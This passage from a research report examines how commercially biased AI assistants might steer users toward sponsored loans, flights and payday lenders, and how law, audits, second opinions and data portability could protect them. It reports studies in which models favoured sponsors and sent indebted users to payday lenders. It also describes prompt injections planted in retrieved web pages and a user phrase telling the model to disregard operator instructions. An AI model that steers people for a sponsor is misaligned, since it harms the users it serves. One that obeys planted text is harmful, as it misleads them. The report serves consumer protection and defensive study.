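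Defenders of the proposal can answer that directors must pursue profit within the law. An operator's shareholders couldn't demand a £200 commission that the law forbade, just as a factory's shareholders can't demand that it break pollution rules. Many investment advisers that owe clients a fiduciary duty also have shareholders. In the American mystery-shopper study described earlier, advisers with this duty gave less biased advice than those who were only brokers, though the duty may not have been the only difference between them.

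This answers the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible, but Khan and Pozen's practical objection remains. A company that earns commissions has a reason to lobby for a weak duty and test its limits, while one funded by subscriptions can be loyal at little cost. A strict duty could also backfire if operators stopped giving personal advice. Mills reports that only about 9 per cent of UK consumers receive traditional regulated financial advice, so many people who lost access to an imperfect chatbot would have no professional to replace it.

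### British consumer law

Consumer law protects users even without a fiduciary relationship. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in its March 2026 paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, that the law applies whether a person or an AI makes a decision, so a business can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The CMA also says an AI agent is likely to break the law if it "steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests".

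The CMA can now enforce these rules without first going to court, and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global annual turnover (Black, 2026, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*). In guidance published alongside its paper, the CMA says it expects businesses to train AI agents to respect consumer law, have people review the agents' performance regularly, and fix problems promptly, particularly where an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones (Reed Smith, *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*).

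On 30 October the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. The official summary, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), says the statement explains how existing rules apply and does not create new ones. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to consider how they disclose any commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, who is responsible for mistakes and how consumers can put things right.

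The regulators had an early test when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain in November. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the data-protection regulator. This shows that regulators can influence a product quickly without a court case. But slanted recommendations are much harder to find than problems in the terms of service, which are public.

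### When does an answer become financial advice?

The FCA regulates particular activities, whatever technology a company uses to carry them out. An assistant can therefore move from an unregulated activity to a regulated one within a single conversation.

| What the assistant does | Likely position in Britain |
|---|---|
| Explains what a fixed rate is | General information, usually unregulated |
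| Recommends a particular mortgage based on the household's income | May be regulated advice |
| Introduces the household to a lender | May be credit broking |
| Makes a payment for the household | May be a regulated payment service |

The roof loan is hard to place in these categories. British law regulates personal recommendations of mortgages and investments, but has no general category for advice on ordinary unsecured loans. The assistant's operator may fall outside financial regulation if the assistant only names a lender, but may need authorisation as a credit broker if the assistant sends the household to the lender for a fee. If the household wanted the loan to pay off older debts, the conversation might count as debt advice, which is regulated separately.

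In November the FCA warned that a company can't avoid these rules by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. After an update, an operator may also have to reconsider whether the rules apply to it. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that starts by explaining a household's spending and later recommends credit or helps with applications.

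According to Mills, a chatbot can give highly personal recommendations without clearly crossing the present boundary into regulated activity, and users may not realise that they have little or no right to compensation. Regulated firms, meanwhile, say the rules prevent them from offering similar help. Britain has introduced "targeted support", which lets authorised firms recommend pension and investment options to groups of people with similar characteristics. A chatbot that knows someone's income, debts and plans can make much more specific recommendations.

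Mills recommends that the FCA review how people use general-purpose AI for mortgages, debt, savings and investments, and complete the review within three to six months. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change the boundary of regulation, or leave things as they are. For the longer term, he suggests asking for stronger powers over activities and technology suppliers outside the FCA's normal reach. He warns that paid placement and referral fees could become established there before the rules cover them.

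The FCA is more cautious about extending its remit. Jessica Rusu, an FCA board member, said in October that its answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer", according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. The same month, the FCA's chief executive told MPs that the boundary might eventually need to shift, but that this was a question for society and parliament, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports.

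For now, the FCA is asking AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. It has some reason to, since only 40 per cent of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). But even with a disclaimer, the household would still have the same expensive loan.

### A public adviser

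Mills also proposes a free AI service, run in the public interest, to help people with matters such as debt, pensions and savings. He worries that the best commercial assistants may become available only to people who pay, or may have conflicts of interest. The people who most need help would then have the least access to impartial advice. The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that already provides free guidance, could play a central part in running the service.

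A service like this would have no reason to recommend the 9 per cent loan. But it would still need reliable funding, and people would have to prefer it to the assistant already on their phone. Mills suggests several ways to provide the service, including joining up existing services or paying an outside company to build it.

The FCA has decided to build on existing work instead of creating a new tool. It says it is acting on the review's other six recommendations.

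### The United States

The main American protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which predates computers and bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Failing to mention a payment can therefore be deceptive, even if the company says nothing false.

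The FTC has already applied this rule to paid loan rankings. In 2020 it accused LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, of claiming that its rankings were objective while selling higher positions to lenders. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle the case. An assistant that called itself impartial while favouring lenders that paid its operator would look very similar to LendEDU. If it made no such claim, the FTC would have to argue that failing to disclose the payments was itself misleading.

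The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, so the threat is weaker than the CMA's. Other laws may also apply. American investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under a law on securities, such as shares and bonds, but an ordinary personal loan isn't a security. It is less clear what that law requires of a chatbot that charges a subscription and discusses a user's own investments.

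The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, proposed a stricter rule on conflicts of interest in July 2023. It would have covered brokers and investment advisers that used predictive technology to deal with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. Critics objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have covered a chatbot company unless it was also a broker or investment adviser, and it would not have covered the roof loan.

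A newer proposal, the AI AGENT Act, is aimed directly at disloyal agents. Senator Mark Warner published it on 29 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the Act would prevent large online platforms from offering agents that secretly served the platform at the user's expense. If a shopper used Alexa to buy from Amazon, for example, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa acted in the shopper's interests. People could also choose an independent agent with a legal duty of loyalty. Goodman notes that such agents would need to understand what a particular user wants, and that users would need to see what their agents were doing. Neither condition is yet in place.

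### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system that has this effect is covered even if distorting behaviour was not its objective. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

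Financial harm can count, but an extra £570 of interest may not be significant enough. The case would be stronger if an assistant drew people into debts they couldn't repay. The Act separately bans AI systems that exploit someone's social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that sent people in serious money trouble to payday lenders, as most models did in the experiment described earlier, might therefore break the law even if recommending sponsored flights did not.

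Ordinary EU consumer law is probably more useful in the loan example. Traders may not leave out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, and they must disclose payments for a higher place in search results. The second rule clearly covers a comparison site that sells the top place in its list. It is less certain how courts would apply it to an assistant that compares lenders without showing the comparison and recommends only one, although the household would be even less likely to notice the payment.

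The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation online. It finished a public consultation in October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the Act can become law, so it does not yet protect the household.

### The sponsored loan under each rule

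For comparison, the table applies each set of rules as if the household lived in the relevant place.

| Rule | Recommending the dearer loan and hiding the £200 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | Probably unlawful | Showing that it affected borrowers' decisions |
| UK financial regulation | Unlawful if the operator acts as a credit broker without authorisation | Showing that it did more than name a lender |
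| US ban on deception | Probably unlawful, especially if the operator claims to be impartial | Showing that people were likely to be misled |
| EU consumer law | Probably unlawful | Deciding whether the answer counts as a search result, if the case relies on that rule |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful | Showing manipulation and significant harm |
| Fiduciary duty | A clear breach if the duty applies | Showing that the operator undertook to be loyal |

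In Britain, the FCA's rules require even an authorised credit broker to disclose a commission that could affect its impartiality or the customer's decision.

An operator could try to stay within the law by labelling the loan "Sponsored" while still describing it more favourably than its rival. The label would weaken a case based on hiding the payment, though regulators could still object if the answer as a whole misled people. The label might not help the household much, since labels made little difference in the e-book experiment. An operator accused of hiding a payment could cite that result to argue that a label would not have changed the borrower's decision. A regulator would then do better to challenge the slanted comparison than the missing label.

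The case is also harder if no lender pays. The operator might own the lender, or its search tool might omit the 7 per cent loan because of a business agreement that doesn't mention loans. Consumer law can still apply, but there is no £200 payment to cite as evidence. If the model favours the lender only because the lender's name appeared often in the training text, the operator may have broken no rule about hidden advertising, even though the household loses the same £570.

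The household would have to prove that the cheaper loan was available to it, that the assistant had found it, and that the commission affected the answer. It could not do so from the conversation alone, and £570 is too little to justify an expensive lawsuit by one borrower. A regulator can demand contracts, system prompts and internal tests, but it needs some reason to investigate.

Suppose 10,000 households take the sponsored loan. They lose £5.7 million between them, while the operator earns £2 million in commissions. If the only penalty is a £10 million fine, the scheme is profitable when the chance of punishment is below one in five. If the operator would also have to repay the borrowers' losses, the threshold falls to about one in eight.

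## Do second opinions, audits and data portability protect users?

The household with the sponsored roof loan would struggle to win a lawsuit, but before signing it could have asked a second assistant, worded its question differently, paid for an adviser that takes no commissions, or run a model on its own computer. Auditors could have tested the assistant, and portable data would have made it easier to leave. Each of these safeguards addresses only some of the problems.

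### When a second biased adviser helps

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice. Both experts know the truth. The first gives its advice, the second hears it and responds, and then the user decides.

Suppose one adviser wants the household with $100,000 in savings to invest $2,500 more than is best, and another wants it to invest about $11,100 more. Krishna and Morgan's results for this case imply the following typical errors.

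| Whose advice the household uses | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The less biased adviser only | $9,100 |
| The more biased adviser only | $18,200 |
| Both, when each knows about the other | $15,700 at best |
| Both, when neither knows about the other | $9,000 |

Krishna and Morgan show that, in their model, a second adviser biased in the same direction as the first never helps. If the first exaggerates a little, the second has no reason to correct it. A household with two such advisers would do better to ignore the more biased one.

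People usually ask two chatbots in separate windows, so neither sees the other's answer. A household deciding how much to invest could then use the lower of the two recommended amounts, and if only one adviser exaggerated, the amount invested would not change. But that adviser would also lose nothing by exaggerating, and the method fails if both do it. Pasting the first answer into the second chat removes even the protection against a single exaggerating adviser.

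Advisers with opposite biases are much more useful. Suppose a fund company's adviser wants the household to invest $5,000 too much, and a bank's adviser wants it to invest too little because the bank earns money from deposits. The household follows the bank adviser's figure unless the fund adviser then names one at least $10,000 higher, in which case it follows that one.

If the best amount is $40,000, the fund adviser would like $45,000. When the bank honestly says $40,000, the fund adviser could disagree and get $50,000, but it would gain nothing because $50,000 and $40,000 are equally far from $45,000. If the bank says $38,000, the fund adviser prefers to disagree and get $48,000. Because this investment is larger than the one honesty would have produced, the bank tells the truth.

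This works whenever the best amount is below $90,000. Above that, the fund adviser cannot name a figure $10,000 higher. The household's typical error falls from $12,600 with only the fund adviser to about $900 with both. But if both advisers are so biased that they would always push for everything or nothing, the household learns nothing from either. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that letting advisers with opposite biases rebut each other can reveal the whole truth.

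Two commercial assistants may have opposite biases on one question and the same bias on another. If different lenders pay their providers, the assistants will disagree about which lender a household should choose. But both providers earn more if the household borrows now than if it saves for a year, so a second opinion is less likely to reveal that the household shouldn't borrow at all.

Other models of competition between advisers also give mixed results. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can increase or reduce the information people receive, depending on what each adviser is able to reveal. Wu and Ye, in a laboratory study with the same title, found that two competing advisers revealed more in total than one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) models advisers who commit in advance to what they will reveal,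 after which the user chooses one of them. If the advisers are even slightly unsure of each other's aims, the user gets the full benefit of their information. For this result to apply to AI, operators would need a credible way to make such commitments, and most users cannot check them.

### When the first adviser expects a second opinion

An adviser who knows that clients consult chatbots can adjust their own advice to cancel out the chatbot's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict the AI's answer, perhaps by asking the same chatbot, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it. In the model, the client takes every recommendation at face value and combines them.

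Suppose a bank wants a household to invest $50,000, and the household's AI would recommend $40,000. If the household hears both figures, it takes the average.

| Chance that the household asks its AI | What the bank recommends | Result if the household doesn't ask | Result if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | – |
| 1/2 | $52,000 | $52,000 | $46,000 |
| 2/3 | $53,300 | $53,300 | $46,700 |
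| 1 | $60,000 | – | $50,000 |

The bank does worst when the chance is two in three, because it then misses its target by $3,300 whatever the household does. If the household always asks, the bank says $60,000 and gets exactly what it wanted.

If $40,000 is the best amount, the second opinion protects the household only while the bank is unsure whether the household will ask for one. Because some people ask, the bank inflates the figure it gives everyone, which leaves those who never ask worse off. But if the bank is right and the AI is wrong, inflating the figure helps the household reach a better decision.

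The bank can't fully offset an answer it can't predict, so a household might get more protection from an assistant that draws on the household's own history than from a public chatbot's standard answer. The model also assumes that clients never suspect the adviser of adjusting its advice, but they may begin to once the practice becomes common.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people, using prewritten recommendations instead of live AI. Participants who saw advice from two AI sources still gave their own initial forecast about a third of the weight. In some rounds, they had to type a short code in ten seconds or less to see the second AI's advice. Some didn't try and others failed, so even a small inconvenience can stop people from getting a second opinion.

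### Different companies, same mistakes

A second opinion catches an honest mistake only if the second adviser doesn't make it too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

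The team also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, the share would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected were probably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.

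Taking a vote among models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but a user wouldn't know which one.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula in the section on markets, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by 8 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 32 per cent if the correlation is 0.2.

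Even in a very large panel, all the models can miss the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers and found 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 per cent) that every model missed. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent. In a smaller group of 15 models, tested on a broad mix of questions, errors correlated almost as strongly between models from different developers (0.46) as between models from the same developer (0.53). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no advantage in mixing companies when leading models judged which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google's own models.

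All these tests concern mistakes that nobody paid for. A second opinion should be better at exposing a paid slant than at catching a common misconception, because if a lender sponsors one assistant, a rival company has no reason to make its own assistant favour the same lender. If two assistants name different lenders, the household has reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, since both assistants could be making the same mistake.

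### What users can type

Users can also try to protect themselves by how they word their question. Maier and colleagues tried four requests in the flight experiment, including the one for a comparison table described earlier. The results below show how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
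| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

Asking for a table worked best, but the prompt also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone worked almost as well, so the experiment can't show how much the table added. The user's request also worked much better than an operator's system prompt instructing GPT-4o to serve only the customer. The system prompt lowered sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 per cent, while the request for a table lowered them to zero.

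Maier and colleagues did not test what happens if the operator takes countermeasures. It could tell the model to put the sponsor at the top of every table and to include a column for "flexibility" but none for fees, or it could remove the cheapest flight before the model receives the list. Asking the model to disregard the operator's instructions may also become less effective as developers train models to prioritise those instructions over the user's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which follows this order of priority closely, still chose the sponsor in 13 per cent of trials after that request.

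An operator has little reason to counter the trick of asking for a table while few people use it. If 2 per cent of users did so, the operator would lose about 2 per cent of the sales it gains by steering users. Countering the trick would be worthwhile only if schools or consumer groups taught it to everyone, as Maier and colleagues would like.

Naming a criterion is probably the most durable part of the method, because an operator can't easily pass off a $1,200 flight as cheaper than a $500 one. But users have to know what matters. "Cheapest" is a better rule for similar flights than for mortgages with different fees and penalties. A criterion is even less useful to someone in serious debt who asks for help and gets the name of a payday lender, because that person isn't comparing products. The researchers didn't test the four requests in that case.

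General warnings to be careful work less well. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to be wary of unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources. With this instruction, the share of cases in which misleading web pages fooled the models rose by 10.5 percentage points across the twelve tested. A stricter rule, which accepted only brands that appeared in at least four of ten retrieved pages, discarded 52 to 73 per cent of legitimate recommendations.

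A defence that works on one model may fail on another. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), an instruction planted in the retrieved text cut the rate at which Anthropic's Opus model recommended the brand concerned from 54 to 8 per cent. One protective prompt raised the rate by 26 percentage points with Opus but brought no recovery with Anthropic's Sonnet. Users who copy a protective prompt from the internet therefore can't assume that it will work on their own assistant, or keep working after the next update.

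### Auditing an adviser

An auditor can compare an assistant's advice with the advice it would have given without the sponsor, which no single user can do. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the two. If an assistant recommends a lender in 48 per cent of answers when the lender pays and in 35 per cent when it doesn't, with nothing else changed, the influence is 13 percentage points.

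A paired test measures whether sponsorship affects an adviser's recommendations. The auditor asks the same question twice with the same user details, prices and list of lenders, changing only which lender is the sponsor, and then looks at the pairs in which the recommendation changed. If sponsorship has no effect, about half of those changes should favour the sponsor. If 65 of 100 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than one audit in 200.

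This method can detect a slant in wording or omission, but the auditor has to decide what to count. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three AI judges, whose results put the share of sponsored recommendations at 47, 65 and 71 per cent. The results differed even more on whether replies had hidden the sponsorship. The judges' rates after the four user requests were much closer, within about 5 points of each other on average. An auditor should therefore check a sample by hand, and be much more confident that a sponsor changed the advice than about the exact share of slanted answers.

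*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) sets out a test that can be run without knowing who the sponsor is. Six models each answer 150 real requests for advice on cars, three times each. In a fresh conversation, a model chooses between the first recommendation and a car that an online community had suggested, without being told where either came from. If an assistant's recommendations regularly lost this comparison, an auditor would have a reason to investigate. But if the developer had trained the judging model to favour the same brand, the test could miss the bias.

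What an auditor can find depends heavily on access.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | What the public product recommends | The auditor can't turn sponsorship off |
| A test version with a sponsorship switch | The effect of payment on advice | The operator may give customers a different version |
| System prompts, contracts and records of past answers | Whether the tested version matches the real one, and who pays | Biased training leaves no readable instruction |

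An auditor needs all three, because each covers a gap in the others. Even then, personalised advice is hard to sample. A new test account has no history, while a real user may have told the assistant about two years of debts and worries. An audit covering five income levels, five age groups, four levels of debt, and both new and long-standing users would need 200 profiles. At 470 answers per profile, the number needed to detect one moderate effect in the earlier calculation, the audit would need 94,000 answers for a single question about loans.

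The operator could make this much easier by rerunning a random sample of real questions with sponsorship turned off and giving the auditor only the differences between the answers. The test would use the users' actual histories without showing them to outsiders. The auditor would still need to check that the operator had drawn the sample fairly.

An audit can deter steering without catching every case. In the earlier example of 10,000 sponsored loans, audits would only have to raise the chance of a fine above one in five to make the scheme unprofitable.

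### Taking one's data elsewhere

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users download their past conversations. A user can also ask one assistant to list what it remembers about them, then paste the list into a rival assistant. This is enough to move facts such as a salary or a plan to buy a car, though the new assistant may interpret them differently.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart give people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. People can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company where technically feasible. This right clearly covers the messages a user typed, but generally not the conclusions a company has drawn about the user. It is therefore uncertain how far it covers an assistant's summary of someone's preferences. The United States has no general federal right of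 this kind, although some states, including California, have one.

Moving the files removes only some of the switching costs described earlier. Suppose portability halves a household's switching costs from $200 to $100. If the household looks two years ahead and notices only a tenth of its losses, then by the formula in the section on switching, it would leave once its losses passed about $42 a month, instead of $83. Losses just under that threshold would still add up to about $1,000 over the two years.

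Portability can also create problems. A new operator that receives a file listing a household's debts and illnesses learns at once where the household is vulnerable. The old assistant's bias might also carry over in its summary, for instance if it recorded that the household "prefers" a lender the assistant had promoted.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, argue that moving a profile does little for users who can't control what happens to it afterwards. They want users to be able to share only part of it, limit its use to a stated purpose and withdraw access later. They also propose a profile that records current wishes, such as a request not to see anything about loans this month, as well as past behaviour. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a working system.

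### Paying for an adviser or running one

A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year. On a $300,000 mortgage, an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves about $300 in the first year, so the subscription pays for itself if it keeps biased advice from raising the borrower's rate by that much. Someone who mostly asks about recipes has much less to gain.

An ad-free subscription deals only with the conflict created by paid advertising. Qiu and Mei point out that paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preferencing for competition law, and manipulation by outsiders for better security.

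Some users could pay for each answer through an API and write the system prompt themselves. At the prices given earlier for GPT-6 Luna, 300 questions a month, each with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token reply, would cost about 14 cents. The larger GPT-6.1 Terra would cost $1.35. Web searches would cost extra, and users would lose the consumer product's memory and bank connections unless they built replacements. The developer would still control the model's training.

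Running a downloadable model at home gives the user the most control. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. One with 120 billion takes up 60 gigabytes, more memory than most home computers have. Maier and colleagues found that models of both sizes often favoured the sponsor when the system prompt encouraged it. A model run at home would not have such a prompt, but misleading web pages could still influence its answers.

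How much worse downloadable models are than the leading ones depends on the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading models were better at judging answers on one standard test, but their advantage largely disappeared on another that focused on safety. Neither test measured mortgage advice. A small model run at home may be good enough to check whether a recommendation ignores fees but still be a poor choice for finding the best of 50 loans.

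None of these options keeps users in practice at making their own judgements. To stay in practice, the household would have to write down its own choice before asking for advice, as the participants in the forecasting experiment did.

| Safeguard | Biased motive | Hidden steering | Lost skill | Switching cost | Correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second assistant | No effect | Helps if the biases differ | No effect | Lower, because a replacement is ready | Helps little |
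| User's own criterion or table | No effect | Helps if the options are complete | Helps slightly | No effect | No effect |
| Independent audit | Makes steering riskier | Helps most when the auditor can turn sponsorship off | No effect | No effect | Can detect it |
| Data portability | Helps slightly, by making it easier to leave | No effect | No effect | Lower, but not zero | No effect |
| Ad-free subscription | Removes advertising income only | Helps partly | No effect | No clear effect | No effect |
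| Model run at home | Removes the operator's motive | Training and web pages remain | No effect | Low once set up | Helps only if its mistakes differ |
| Deciding before asking | No effect | Gives the user something to compare | Helps | Lower, because the user depends less on the adviser | Helps if users think independently |
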